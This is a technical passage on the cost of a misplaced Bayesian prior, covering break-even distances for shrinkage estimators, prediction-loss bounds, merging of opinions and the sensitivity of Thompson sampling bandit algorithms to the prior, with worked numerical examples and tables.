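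Let the prior be normal with mean m and variance t, and let the average of the readings, x̄, have variance s around the true value. If the true value lies at a distance D from m, the mean squared error with the prior has one part from noise and one from bias:

```
estimate:             a·x̄ + (1 − a)·m,   where a = t / (t + s)
mean squared error:   a²s + (1 − a)²D²
```

Without the prior the error is s. The prior helps when a²s + (1 − a)²D² is less than s. Subtracting a²s and dividing by (1 − a)² gives

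```
D² < s(1 + a) / (1 − a) = 2t + s
```

The break-even distance is therefore √(2t + s). In the running example, t is 1 and s is 0.25, so the prior helps if the true value lies within 1.5 of the prior mean.

| Distance of the true value from the prior mean | Mean squared error with the prior | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.16 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| 1.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.32 | 0.25 |
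| 3 | 0.52 | 0.25 |

At the actual distance of 3, the prior roughly doubles the error, to 0.52. Bias contributes 0.36 of this, which is the regret in the single run where the readings average exactly 3. The remaining 0.16 comes from noise, which that run lacks. The prior can reduce the error by at most 0.09, but at a distance of 10 it would add 3.91.

Even if the prior were correct, about 13% of the true values would lie beyond the break-even distance, but the prior would still reduce the average error from 0.25 to 0.20. Detecting that a prior is past break-even is a separate problem.

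The break-even condition extends easily to true values that come from a distribution P, because the error depends only on D² and D² can be averaged over P. If P has variance v and its mean lies a distance b from the prior mean, the prior helps on average when

```
b² + v < 2t + s
```

For a series of quantities with variance 1 and four readings each, the right-hand side is 2.25. When the means of P and Q are 1 apart, the left-hand side is 2 and the prior still helps slightly, with an average error of 0.24. When they are 3 apart, the left-hand side is 10 and the average error is 0.56. The correct prior would give an average error of 0.20 in both cases. The prior with its mean off by 1 is therefore worse than the correct prior but better than none, and an evaluator who measures only the loss relative to P might discard it.

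### Far off and held too firmly

Samaniego and Reneau posed the break-even question for a wider class of estimators in 1994. Their comparison involves a frequentist estimator, which uses the data without a prior, and a Bayesian estimator, which takes a weighted average of the frequentist estimate and a prior guess. Neath and Langenfeld (2012), in *A Note on the Comparison of the Bayesian and Frequentist Approaches*, review the result. It applies where the best frequentist estimator is clear, such as a sample mean or a sample proportion. With weight a on the data, the Bayesian estimator has the smaller mean squared error exactly when

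```
D² / s < (1 + a) / (1 − a)
```

This is the normal condition before the substitution for a, and it does not require a normal prior.

The right-hand side is never below 1, so a guess that is off by less than one standard deviation of the sampling noise helps whatever weight it receives, even if the estimator ignores the data. A worse guess can also help if it receives little enough weight. When the guess is off by three standard deviations, the Bayesian estimator matches the frequentist one if the data receive a weight of 0.8, and does better if they receive more. Neath and Langenfeld conclude that the Bayesian estimator does better unless its user is "both misguided (poor prior estimate) and stubborn (undue weight on the prior estimate)".

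The system in the running example has both faults. Its guess of 0 is six standard deviations of sampling noise from the true value, so it would need a weight of about 0.95 on the data to do as well as it would with no prior, but it uses 0.8. Keeping the same guess but raising the prior standard deviation from 1 to about 2.1 would give it that weight, though widening a prior has drawbacks too.

Samaniego tested how often people make both mistakes. He asked 99 students to guess what share of the 758 pages in an edition of Somerset Maugham's *Of Human Bondage* begin with a word of six or more letters. Each student also chose how much weight to give the data, which would come from a random sample of ten pages. The true share was 228 out of 758, or 0.3008, and the sample proportion has a standard deviation of 0.145.

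By the threshold condition, estimates from 88 of the 99 students had a smaller mean squared error than the sample proportion. For 66 of these students, the guess alone was good enough to beat the sample proportion. The other 22 beat it because they gave the data enough weight. One student's guess of 0.730 was badly wrong, but the student's estimate still beat the sample proportion because it put a weight of 0.8 on the data.

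That student won very narrowly, with a mean squared error of 0.0208 against 0.0210. The small sample also helped the students. A weight of 0.8 on ten pages makes the prior equivalent to two and a half extra pages. With the same prior and a sample of 100 pages, the student would have lost by less than half a percent. The experiment shows that ordinary guesses can improve estimates from very scarce data when the subject is familiar. Most students are familiar with word lengths in an English novel, so the success rate of 88 in 99 is weak evidence about priors for unfamiliar environments.

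### Interval estimates

Neath and Langenfeld extend the comparison to 95% intervals. The Bayesian interval is centred closer to the prior guess than the frequentist interval and is shorter by a factor of √a. An evaluator comparing the two has to penalize both length and error.

A simple loss function assigns a penalty of 1 to an interval that misses the true value, plus a penalty for the interval's length. Neath and Langenfeld reject this loss because the usual Bayesian interval doesn't minimize it, even in expectation under its own prior, and the optimal interval is wider. They instead penalize the distance by which an interval misses, plus its length, because both usual intervals are optimal under that loss for their respective priors.

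With this loss, 90 of the 99 students' Bayesian intervals beat the frequentist interval. When the sampling variance is 1, the frequentist interval's length contributes 0.098 to its expected loss and its misses contribute 0.018, so a Bayesian interval can win by being shorter even if it misses more often. Of the 90 winning intervals, 14 had less than a 95% chance of containing the true share, so an evaluator who insisted on 95% coverage would reject them. For one of those 14, the chance was 69.4%.

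The guess alone did much worse here than in the comparison of point estimates. An estimator that ignores the data gives an "interval" of zero length, which wins only if the guess is within about 0.12 standard deviations of the truth. Nine students guessed that closely, compared with the 66 whose guesses alone won as point estimates.

### How the comparison rule affects the verdict

The choice of loss also determines which divergence, or measure of distance between distributions, matters. Relative entropy corresponds to logarithmic loss. Jewson and colleagues note that every other proper scoring rule (one that rewards a forecaster for reporting honest beliefs) has its own divergence, and these divergences can rank the same two priors differently.

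In the running example, however, the break-even distance hardly depends on the loss. The following conditions compare the assumed prior with no prior after four readings:

| Comparison rule | The prior wins if |
|---|---|
| Mean squared error at the true value | the distance is below 1.50 |
| Chance that the estimate is within 0.5 of the true value | the distance is below 1.40 |
| Logarithmic loss of the reported distribution | the distance is below 1.45 |
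| Neath and Langenfeld's loss for 95% intervals | the distance is below 1.57 |
| Mean squared error averaged over P | b² + v is below 2.25 |
| Largest mean squared error over all possible true values | never |

The choice of loss function affects the size of the penalty, and it matters more when the prior has a larger weight, as the results for guesses without data show. At a distance of 3, the chance of an estimate within 0.5 of the true value falls from 68% without the prior to 40% with it. That penalty is limited because the chance can't fall below zero, but squared error grows without limit as the distance increases.

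A worst-case rule favors using no prior, whatever the distance between the prior mean and the true value. De Luca, Magnus and Peracchi (2025), in *Bayesian Estimation of the Normal Location Model*, note that the estimator without a prior is the unique minimax estimator, meaning that its largest mean squared error is lower than that of any other. It is also admissible, so no other estimator is at least as good for every true value and better for some. With a normal prior, the mean squared error has no upper limit because the bias grows in proportion to the distance.

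Yet an estimator that always reports 0, which De Luca and colleagues call the "silly" estimator, has a smaller mean squared error than the minimax estimator whenever the true value is within one standard deviation of the sampling noise from 0. Judging estimators only by their worst case ignores this gain, however likely the true value is to be that close to 0.

De Luca and colleagues compare estimators by their maximum regret, where regret is an estimator's mean squared error minus the lowest possible one for the same true value. In units of the sampling variance, the estimator without a prior has a maximum regret of 1, because an estimator that always returns 0 makes no error when the true value is 0. They report lower maximum regrets for four priors centred on 0 with heavier tails than the normal, from 0.45 for a Weibull prior to 0.63 for a Cauchy prior. All four are therefore better than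 no prior on maximum regret, although having no prior gives a lower worst-case error.

Using "no prior" is itself a choice of prior here. Neath and Langenfeld point out that the frequentist estimator is the limit of Bayesian estimators as the weight on the data approaches 1, so comparing a prior with none is also comparing an informative prior with an uninformative one. The frequentist estimator also needs data. Before the first reading there is no average to report, and a website with no record of a user's clicks must still choose an article to show.

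For a website with thousands of users, the average over P is the natural rule, since revenue from users the prior describes well can make up for clicks lost on the others. The measuring system has only one quantity to estimate, and when the true value is 3 away from the prior mean, using the prior is worse than using no prior under every rule in the table.

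## How much data it takes to overcome a wrong prior

After four readings, the prior in the running example roughly doubles the mean squared error. More readings soon make this penalty small, but a prior this far from the truth never becomes an advantage. After n readings, the mean squared error is (n + 9)/(n + 1)² with the prior and 1/n without it. The prior therefore makes the error 62% larger after nine readings, 7% larger after 100 and 0.7% larger after 1,000.

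Similar results hold for any system that receives data without influencing them, as a weather forecaster does.

### A limit on total prediction loss

Suppose the true environment h* is on the system's list of hypotheses and has prior weight w. The system predicts each observation by averaging the hypotheses' predictions, weighted by their posterior probabilities. Its probability for a whole sequence x of observations is then

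```
m(x) = Σ q(h) p(x | h)  ≥  w p(x | h*)
```

because the sum contains the term for h* and no term is negative. Rearranging and taking logarithms gives

```
ln( p(x | h*) / m(x) )  ≤  ln(1/w)
```

The probability of a sequence is the product of the probabilities of its successive observations, so the left-hand side is a sum over observations. This sum is the system's total log loss minus that of a forecaster who knows h*. The limit does not depend on the length of the sequence or on the other hypotheses, and it holds even if the observations are not independent.

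In 1978, Solomonoff proved a limit on the expected total error from a wrong prior for binary data, and *Convergence and Error Bounds for Universal Prediction of Nonbinary Sequences* extends it to observations with any finite number of values. The limit is ln(1/w), where w is the prior weight on the truth, so a weight of one in a million adds at most 13.8 nats of expected error over all time. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) points out that the limit is zero for a system that is certain of the truth from the start.

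By Bayes' rule, the posterior weight of h* is w p(x | h*)/m(x), so the total excess loss is the logarithm of the factor by which the weight of h* has grown. If the data eventually identify h*, its weight approaches 1 and the total approaches ln(1/w). If another hypothesis on the list makes the same predictions as h*, both the weight and the total stay lower.

A limit on log loss also limits other kinds of error. Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, considers a system that always guesses the outcome it thinks most probable. In a deterministic environment, each wrong guess means the system gave the actual outcome a probability of at most one half. If its prior gives the true environment a weight of one in a million, the system can make at most 19 wrong guesses, since 2²⁰ is more than a million. If the environment is a coin that lands heads 60% of the time, even a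 forecaster who knows this is wrong on 40% of tosses. By Leike's bound for such cases, the system makes on average at most 13.8/0.1 = 138 more wrong guesses than this forecaster over all time.

The limit holds even when the list contains only a close approximation to the truth. In *Optimality of Universal Bayesian Sequence Prediction for General Loss and Alphabet*, Hutter adds the relative entropy between the truth and the approximation to the logarithmic term for the approximation's weight. If the list has a coin with a 0.59 probability of heads instead of the true 0.6, this adds about 2 nats over 10,000 tosses.

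### Averages and single runs

In any single run, the system's actual log loss exceeds the informed forecaster's by at most ln(1/w). An evaluator who knows the truth can instead add up the loss expected before each observation, which measures how wrong the predictions are. This total stays below ln(1/w) on average but can exceed it in a particular run.

For example, suppose a coin is fair, but the system gives this hypothesis a prior weight of one in a million and puts the rest on the hypothesis that the coin always lands heads. Before the first toss, the expected excess loss is 6.6 nats. If the coin lands heads, the system becomes more confident that it always will, and the expected excess loss for the next toss rises to 6.9 nats. One run in 16 starts with four heads, and in such a run the expected excess losses for the first five tosses add up to 36 nats.

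*Concentration and Confidence for Discrete Bayesian Sequence Predictors* (Lattimore, Hutter and Sunehag, 2013) proves upper limits on the second total that hold with high probability. For a weight of one in a million, the total stays below 228 nats in at least 95% of runs. The example shows that no general 95% guarantee for this weight could be lower than 36 nats.

### Waiting times

The limit on total loss does not state when the system will stop making bad predictions. For independent observations, the answer depends on how fast the odds change. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, show that each observation raises the log-odds of the truth against a rival hypothesis by their relative entropy, on average. If D is this relative entropy and the truth starts with odds of K to 1 against it, the expected log-odds reach zero after

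```
n = ln K / D
```

observations.

Suppose a coin lands heads with probability 0.6 and the system mostly believes that it is fair. Each toss contributes

```
D = 0.6 ln(0.6/0.5) + 0.4 ln(0.4/0.5) = 0.020 nats
```

Odds of 99 to 1 against the truth then take about 228 tosses to overcome. Odds of a million to one take about 686, so making the prior about ten thousand times worse only triples the wait. The difference between the two hypotheses matters far more:

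| True probability of heads | Nats per toss against a fair coin | Tosses from 99 to 1 | Tosses from a million to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.51 | 0.0002 | 23,000 | 69,000 |
| 0.6 | 0.020 | 228 | 686 |
| 0.9 | 0.37 | 12 | 38 |

The waiting time and the limit on total loss are closely related. While the system still assigns most of its probability to the fair coin, it loses about 0.020 nats per toss. Over 686 tosses this adds up to the limit of 13.8 nats. A coin with a bias of 0.51 takes a hundred times as long to recognise, but the loss per toss is only a hundredth as large.

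These waiting times only bring the expected log-odds to zero, where the two hypotheses are about equally probable. After 686 tosses, the log-odds have a standard deviation of 5.2 nats across runs, so about one run in six still has odds of at least 180 to 1 against the truth. To have a 95% chance of favoring the truth, the system needs about 640 tosses if it starts from 99 to 1 and about 1,260 if it starts from a million to one.

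### When the unknown is continuous

In the running example, w has to be the prior weight on a small interval around 3. After n readings the system can estimate the value to within about 1/√n, so we use an interval of that width, and its prior weight is roughly the prior density at 3 divided by √n. The negative logarithm of this weight is ½ ln n minus the logarithm of the density.

Clarke and Barron made this argument precise in 1990. For a smooth model with d unknown numbers and a prior density q(θ) that is continuous and positive at the true value θ, *Asymptotic Redundancies for Universal Quantum Coding* restates their result as

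```
expected total excess loss ≈ (d/2) ln( n / 2πe ) + ½ ln det I(θ) − ln q(θ)
```

Here I(θ) is the Fisher information, which measures how well one observation distinguishes θ from nearby values. The approximation error vanishes as n grows. The prior appears only in the last term, which doesn't depend on n, so a badly placed prior adds a fixed amount to the total. The part that comes from learning the unknown numbers grows with ln n under any such prior.

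In the running example, d and I(θ) are both 1, and the prior density at 3 is 0.0044. The formula gives a total of ½ ln n + 4.0 nats. For a prior with the same variance but centred on 3, it gives ½ ln n − 0.5. The exact expected totals for normal distributions show how quickly the difference approaches 4.5 nats:

| Readings | Prior centred on 0 | Prior centred on 3 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
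| 1 | 2.35 | 0.10 | 2.25 |
| 4 | 4.00 | 0.40 | 3.60 |
| 100 | 6.27 | 1.81 | 4.46 |
| 1,000 | 7.45 | 2.95 | 4.50 |

After about 22,000 readings, the loss under the well-placed prior also exceeds 4.5 nats, so the misplacement accounts for less than half of the total loss.

Lattimore and Hutter (2014), in *Asymptotics of Continuous Bayes for Non-i.i.d. Sources*, extend this kind of bound to observations that depend on one another. They replace the Fisher information of one observation with an average over the sequence, and the prior still affects the bound through its density at the true parameter.

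The same correction lengthens waiting times. The coin calculation assumed that the system had the exact bias of 0.6 on its list. Suppose it instead gives most of its weight to a fair coin and spreads the rest evenly over all biases from 0 to 1. *E-Values, Bayes Risk, Dual Role of Markov's Inequality* (2026) uses Clarke and Barron's result for comparisons of this kind. The expected log evidence against the fair coin is the relative entropy times the number of tosses, minus a correction for having to learn the bias. With the full formula, odds of 99 to 1 in favor of the fair coin take about 340 tosses to overcome instead of 228, and odds of a million to one take about 820 instead of 686.

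### Stable estimation

Clarke and Barron's formula requires the true value, which the system doesn't know. In *Bayesian Statistical Inference for Psychological Research*, Edwards, Lindman and Savage (1963) gave an early numerical test, the principle of stable estimation, that uses only the prior and the data. The posterior is close to what a flat prior would give if the data strongly favor a small region and the prior is nearly flat within that region and not enormously higher elsewhere.

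The test has three conditions. First, under a flat prior, the posterior probability outside a region B is at most α times the probability inside it. Second, the highest prior density in B exceeds the lowest by a factor of at most 1 + β. Third, under the actual prior, the posterior probability outside B is at most γ times the probability inside. The ratio between the actual posterior density and the flat-prior one, at any point in B, then lies between

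```
1 / ( (1 + β)(1 + γ) )   and   (1 + β)(1 + α)
```

The upper limit follows from Bayes' rule. Within B, the prior is at most 1 + β times its lowest value there. The normalizing sum is at least that lowest value times the flat-prior sum over B, and the full flat-prior sum is at most 1 + α times the sum over B. The lower limit follows in the same way.

With four readings that average 3, a flat prior gives a normal posterior with standard deviation 0.5. For α to be one in 10,000, B must run from about 1.05 to 4.95. The prior density is more than 100,000 times as high at the lower end as at the upper end, so the test fails badly. The prior's shape still matters, as the estimate of 2.4 showed.

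If the readings continue to average 3, B shrinks around 3 and the prior density varies less across it. Because the prior falls steeply at 3, it takes about 229,000 readings to bring that variation below 5%. A prior centred on 3 is almost level there, so it meets the same limit after 155 readings. This test is much stricter than most decisions require, because it controls the posterior density throughout B. If only the estimate matters, about 900 readings reduce the prior's effect to a tenth of the standard error.

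### Merging of opinions

Stable estimation compares a prior with a flat one, while Blackwell and Dubins (1962) compared any two probability distributions over infinite sequences of data. Leike states their theorem for a true distribution and a system's beliefs. The theorem assumes that the true distribution is absolutely continuous with respect to the beliefs, meaning that every event the system gives zero probability also has zero true probability. As data accumulate, the total variation distance between the two distributions' predictions for the entire future then falls to zero, with probability one under the true distribution.

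This condition holds whenever the system's prior has a grain of truth, meaning that it includes the true environment. Leike's example is the hypothesis that all ravens are black, which no finite number of ravens can prove. If the hypothesis is true and the prior has a grain of truth, the system's probability for the hypothesis still converges to 1.

The condition can also hold without a grain of truth. Suppose a coin lands heads with probability 2/3 until the first tails and is fair from then on, but the system is certain that the coin is always fair. The system gives the true process no weight, but its predictions are correct after the first tails.

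The theorem also applies to two people's opinions, even if neither is correct. Savage suspected that people could not settle some reasonable differences over probabilities by argument. Data can settle them in the sense that, if both people give zero probability to the same events, each is certain in advance that their predictions will converge as data accumulate.

This condition is demanding when the unknown is continuous. In the running example, the true distribution gives probability 1 to the readings' long-run average being exactly 3, but the system gives it probability zero, and no finite number of readings changes that. The total variation distance over the entire future therefore stays at 1, even though the prediction for the next reading converges to the correct one. Leike discusses this weaker kind of merging for coins of unknown bias, where no single set of beliefs can achieve the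 strong kind for every possible bias.

The theorem also gives no rate of convergence, so its guarantee is the same whether the prior puts a weight of one in a million or one in ten on the truth.

### How far the weight on the truth can fall

Before the odds turn in favor of the truth, misleading data can make them worse. Consider the inverse of the truth's posterior weight, W = 1/w_n, where w_n is the weight after n observations. If the next observation is x, Bayes' rule multiplies W by m(x)/p(x | h*), where m(x) is now the system's probability for x given the data so far. The expected new value under the true environment is

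```
Σ p(x | h*) · W · m(x) / p(x | h*)  =  W Σ m(x)  =  W
```

because the system's probabilities add up to one. The expected value of W therefore stays constant, which makes W a martingale. Liu and Li (2015), in *On the Prior Sensitivity of Thompson Sampling*, prove that this also holds when the system chooses its own actions.

Bengio and colleagues add that the expected value of W falls if the truth rules out an observation that some other hypothesis allows, because the sum then omits that observation. For example, if a coin always lands heads and the system gives equal weight to this hypothesis and to a fair coin, W falls from 2 to 1.5 after the first toss. In general, the expected value of W never rises.

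The expected value of W can stay constant while the system learns. If the truth starts with a weight of 1%, the expected value can remain 100 after any number of observations, although in most runs both the weight and W approach 1. Rare runs of misleading data, in which W becomes enormous, keep the average up.

These runs must be rare, because otherwise they would raise the average. Suppose someone stops watching a run as soon as W reaches some level λ. The expected value of W when they stop is at most its starting value, 1/w. Runs that reach λ contribute at least λ times their probability, so this probability is at most 1/(wλ). This is Ville's inequality. With λ = 1/(δw), it gives

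```
probability that w_n ever falls to δw or below  ≤  δ
```

A true hypothesis that starts with a weight of 1% therefore has at least a 95% chance of staying above 0.05% through all future updates. This holds even when the observations are dependent.

Bengio and colleagues show that the limit is nearly exact when w is small. Suppose the true hypothesis gives the first observation a probability of 5%, its only rival gives that observation 100%, and the two make the same predictions afterwards. The observation occurs in 5% of runs, and in those runs the true hypothesis's weight falls from 1% to 0.0505% and never recovers. Ville's inequality guarantees that the weight will not fall much further, but not that it will rise.

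Lattimore and colleagues use the same reasoning to construct an error limit that the system can compute. Before each observation, the system can calculate the expected information gain about which hypothesis is true. The true hypothesis contributes its current weight times the relative entropy between the correct prediction and the system's own. With probability at least 1 − δ, that weight stays above δw, where w is its starting weight, so the relative entropy is at most the expected gain divided by δw. The value of w is known if the system starts with equal weights. With a million hypotheses and δ = 5%, the limit is 20 million times the expected gain, which makes it useless until the expected gain is tiny.

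The martingale property also underlies regret bounds for Thompson sampling and some cautious decision rules.

### Short horizons and irreversible harm

These guarantees are of little use to a system that receives only a few observations. A news website that shows a user ten articles could predict a 50% chance of a click each time, without any prior. Its total excess log loss would be at most 10 ln 2 = 6.9 nats, whatever the user's tastes. The guarantee for a prior weight of one in a million is 13.8 nats, which is worse than the limit for predicting 50% until the 20th article. If the user's true click rate is 60%, predicting 50% adds only 0.020 nats per article on average, and the guarantee is worse than that for the first 686 articles.

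If harm ends the process, the system may not get to use what it learns. In an experiment by Bengio and colleagues, an episode lasts at most 25 steps and ends early if harm occurs. They calculate that if every step carried a 10% risk of harm, harm would cut short about 93% of the episodes that would otherwise run all 25 steps.

The evidence before the first harm can also favor the wrong hypothesis. Suppose a machine has a 10% chance of exploding each day. A monitoring system assigns 1% probability to this hypothesis and 99% to a daily chance of 0.1%, so it initially computes a risk of about 0.2%. The relative entropy is 0.37 nats per day, which suggests that the data will overcome the prior in about 12 days. But this average includes days with explosions, and only those days provide evidence for the 10% rate. Each day without an explosion favors the 0.1% rate, and after ten such days the odds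 against the 10% rate have risen from 99:1 to about 280:1.

The chance of an explosion within those ten days is 65%. Even an explosion on the 11th day would leave odds of 2.8 to 1 in favor of the safe hypothesis. The system's total excess log loss would still be within the limit of ln(100) = 4.6 nats, and that limit is the same whether the explosion destroys a cheap pump or a whole factory.

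## Loss bounds for agents that choose their own data

The limits on learning time assume that informative data arrive whatever the system does. But a news website records clicks only on the articles it shows, so its prior affects both its choices and the evidence it later receives. Researchers call this kind of task a bandit problem, after the "one-armed bandit" slot machine. At each step, the system chooses one of several actions with unknown average rewards and observes only the reward of that action.

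The running example becomes a bandit problem if the unknown quantity is an action's average reward and each use of the action gives one noisy reading. Suppose the first action's true average is 3 and a second action always gives a reward of exactly 2, so each step spent on the second loses 1 on average. Thompson sampling draws a value for the first action from the posterior and takes that action only if the draw exceeds 2. Under the prior with mean 0 and variance 1, the probability of such a draw is 2.3%, so the first reading takes 44 steps on average. If every reading is exactly 3, the probability rises to 24% after one reading, 50% after two and 69% after three. The system then needs about 52 steps on average to collect four readings and loses about 48 in reward. With a prior centred on 3, four readings take 4.3 steps and the loss is 0.3.

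A system that always took the action with the higher expected reward would never try the first action. Increasing the prior's standard deviation from 1 to 2 would cut the wait for the first reading from 44 steps to about 6, though a wider prior also adds regret of its own.

### A bound for Thompson sampling

Simchowitz and colleagues compare two copies of Thompson sampling in environments that come from P. One copy uses P as its prior and the other uses Q. Let ε be the total variation distance between P and Q, and H the horizon. In any one environment, the average rewards of the best and worst actions differ by at most B. Then

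```
expected reward with prior P − expected reward with prior Q  ≤  2 H² ε B
```

The proof starts with a single step at which both copies have the same history of actions and rewards. Each copy's choice depends only on one draw from its posterior, so their action probabilities differ by at most the total variation distance between the two posteriors.

That distance can be large after a particular history, but its average over the histories that occur under P is at most 2ε. To show this, Simchowitz and colleagues construct a hybrid distribution in which histories have the probabilities that P implies, while the environment follows Q's posterior given the history. The average distance between the two posteriors equals the distance between this hybrid and P's joint distribution of environment and history. By the triangle inequality, it is at most the sum of two distances:

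```
from P's joint distribution to Q's joint distribution    = ε
from Q's joint distribution to the hybrid                ≤ ε
```

The first distance is ε because the likelihood is the same. In the second comparison, both distributions use Q's posterior, so they differ only in the probabilities of histories, which cannot differ by more than the joint distributions do. The same copy of the algorithm can generate the histories throughout, because the posterior after a given history does not depend on how the system chose its actions.

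The last part of the proof runs the two copies in the same environment, sharing their random draws as far as possible. At each step, the chance that they choose differently for the first time is at most 2ε, so the chance that they ever differ is at most 2Hε. Once they differ, they see different data. The proof assumes they never recover, so it allows a loss of B at every step, or HB in total. Multiplying HB by 2Hε gives the bound, 2H²εB. Counting losses only from the first disagreement onward would tighten it to H(H + 1)εB, roughly half.

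### When the bound is informative

No system can lose more than HB in H steps, so the bound is informative only if

```
2 H² ε B < H B,   that is,   ε < 1/(2H)
```

For a website that shows each user ten articles, ε must be below 0.05 for the bound on the loss to be less than all ten clicks. The prior that swaps the shares of politics readers (51%) and sport readers (49%) has ε = 0.02, which gives a bound of 4 clicks out of 10. Two normal distributions with variance 1 and means 1 apart have ε = 0.38, which is too large. If there is a single true environment, the prior must give it more than 95% of its weight. The tighter count relaxes the condition to ε < 1/(H + 1), or about 0.09 for ten steps.

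Simchowitz and colleagues also prove that the quadratic growth can occur. For some pairs of priors, with average rewards between 0 and 1, Thompson sampling with the wrong prior loses about H²ε/2, a quarter of their upper bound. These examples require a long horizon, many more actions than steps, and an ε far below 1/H, so a problem with two or three actions may be much less sensitive to a wrong prior.

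The loss bound's dependence on the square of the horizon, H, is specific to Thompson sampling. A system that could compute the best complete plan, a rule that assigns an action to every possible history, would make only one decision, which plan to follow. If the reward at each step is between 0 and 1, the total reward is between 0 and H, so the 2ε bound for single decisions limits the loss to 2Hε. This argument requires the system to choose the best option under its own prior, so it doesn't apply to Thompson sampling, which doesn't maximize expected total reward even when its prior is correct. The best plan usually takes too much computation to find. With six articles and two possible responses to each, there are about 62 billion histories of ten steps.

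| Horizon | Thompson sampling bound is informative if ε is below | Thompson sampling bound at ε = 0.01 | Best-plan bound at ε = 0.01 | Largest possible loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.05 | 2 | 0.2 | 10 |
| 100 | 0.005 | 200 | 2 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 0.0005 | 20,000 | 20 | 1,000 |

### Which algorithms the bound covers

The proof uses only the fact that, in Thompson sampling, a small change in the posterior causes a small change in the action probabilities. Simchowitz and colleagues call an algorithm n-Monte Carlo if, after any history, the action probabilities under two priors differ by at most n times the distance between the posteriors. Any algorithm that bases its choice on n draws from the posterior is n-Monte Carlo. For example, one variant of Thompson sampling draws k environments and takes the action with the highest value in any of them, so it is k-Monte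 Carlo. The upper bound for an n-Monte Carlo algorithm is 2nH²εB, and the lower bound also grows in proportion to n.

Some algorithms outside this class can lose all the available reward because of an arbitrarily small error in the prior. Simchowitz and colleagues describe one that always takes a particular action if the prior gives any weight to environments where that action is best. If Q gives such environments a weight of one in a billion and P gives them none, the distance between the priors is only one in a billion, but with Q as its prior the algorithm takes the bad action at every step. Choosing the action with the highest posterior mean also falls outside the class, because when two actions are nearly tied, a tiny change in the posterior can switch the choice from one to the other.

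An algorithm can have a small n and still perform poorly. In one experiment there are 20 actions, ten steps and 16 possible environments. The rewards from four of the actions help to identify the environment quickly, but none of the four is the best action in any environment. Thompson sampling never takes them, because it takes only actions that are best in some environment. The knowledge gradient algorithm does take them, because it estimates how much each action's result would improve the next choice. As implemented in the experiment, its n is 4,600, so its bound is informative only if ε is below about one in 92,000. Yet with the correct prior, it earned much more than Thompson sampling did with any prior.

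The wrong prior in this experiment was uniform over the 16 environments, at a distance of 0.65 from the true distribution. The choice of algorithm, rather than the prior, determined whether any testing took place. The knowledge gradient algorithm began with one of the four identifying actions under both priors. With the correct prior it almost always chose the same one, whereas with the wrong prior it chose each of the four equally often.

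### Estimating the prior from past tasks

In the six-action experiment, the actions form two groups of three. Within each group, the actions' average rewards have a correlation of 0.9 across environments. The wrong prior treats all six actions as independent, so a system that uses it learns nothing about an action from the rewards of the other two in its group. The total variation distance between this prior and the true distribution is at least 0.72, more than 14 times the limit of 0.05 for ten steps.

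The bound therefore gives no useful guarantee for a system with the wrong prior. Simchowitz and colleagues found that systems that estimated their priors from earlier environments quickly overtook the system with the wrong prior, even when they ignored the correlations.

The bound also determines how accurate an estimated prior must be. To guarantee a loss of at most λ per environment, the designer needs ε ≤ λ/(2H²B). The number of past environments required grows as 1/ε², and therefore as H⁴/λ². Doubling the horizon requires 16 times as many past environments, and halving the permitted loss requires four times as many.

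The number of past tasks needed also depends on the number of actions. For normal rewards, it grows with the fourth power of the number of actions because the correlations must be estimated, and with the square if the designer already knows them. For rewards that are clicks or no clicks, Simchowitz and colleagues assume that each action's click rate is drawn independently from a beta distribution, which covers values from 0 to 1. The number of tasks needed then grows roughly with the square of the number of actions. A designer who can justify independence therefore needs far fewer past tasks, but the six-action experiment shows how much reward the designer can lose if that assumption is false.

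### One true environment with a small prior weight

Liu and Li study priors that give the true environment any weight p, including weights far too small for the 2H²εB bound. They consider Thompson sampling over T steps with two actions and two hypotheses, one of which is true.

Suppose 60% of readers click on article A, but the website's prior gives only 1% of its weight to that hypothesis and 99% to the hypothesis that 40% do. Under both hypotheses, 50% of readers click on article B. Thompson sampling shows A only when it draws the true hypothesis, which at first happens for one reader in 100. Each showing of A adds 0.081 nats on average to the log-odds of the truth, while clicks on B provide no evidence. A system that saw every reader's response to A would need about 57 readers to overcome odds of 99 to 1. If the log-odds rose at exactly their average rate, Thompson sampling would need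 about 1,265. With odds of a million to one against the truth, the numbers are 170 and 12 million. If p is the prior weight on the true hypothesis, the number of readers needed grows with 1/p under Thompson sampling, compared with ln(1/p) for a system that sees every response to A.

The same reasoning gives the worst-case regret. Let A's click rate be ½ + d if the first hypothesis is true and ½ − d if the second is. For small d, each showing of A provides about 8d² nats, so the wait is about 1/(8d²p) readers and the regret is about 1/(8dp). If the T steps run out first, the regret is about dT. The regret is largest when these two amounts are equal:

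```
d = 1/√(8pT),   regret ≈ √( T/(8p) )
```

With p = 1% and T = 10,000, the gap d is 3.5 percentage points and the regret is about 354 clicks. A larger gap would be easier to detect, and a smaller one would lose fewer clicks per reader.

Liu and Li prove that regret in such problems does grow as √(T/p) when the prior is poor. Their lower bound has a much smaller constant than the rough calculation and comes to only about 4 clicks here, so the actual size of the regret remains uncertain.

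For good priors, the regret grows as √((1 − p)T). The hard case now has a safe action with the same reward under both hypotheses, and a second action that is slightly worse under the true hypothesis but slightly better under the false one. Thompson sampling takes the second action only when it draws the false hypothesis. These growth rates imply that raising the weight on the truth from 1% to 99% reduces the worst-case regret by a factor of about 100, ignoring constants. Over long horizons, the √((1 − p)T) rate is far more informative than the bound 2H²εB, which allows a loss of two million for p = 99% and 10,000 steps.

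The upper bounds assume that neither hypothesis gives any outcome more than s times the probability that the other gives it, which limits how much a single observation can change the posterior. The bounds grow with s, but Liu and Li suspect this is an artefact of their proof, which uses the martingale property of the inverse posterior weight.

The lower limits extend to any countable list of hypotheses with two actions, but Liu and Li leave open whether matching upper limits do. For longer lists, an earlier result gives an upper limit that grows as (√T)/p, which is ten times larger than √(T/p) when p is 1%. The two-model setting also leaves out most of what makes practical priors useful. Liu and Li's analysis assumes no relation between hypotheses, but if similar environments have similar best actions, a system can choose well without identifying the exact truth, even if it gives that truth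 a tiny weight. Thompson sampling, for example, often does well with a uniform prior over a long list of hypotheses, although such a prior gives each one very little weight.

### Counting only errors that affect the decision

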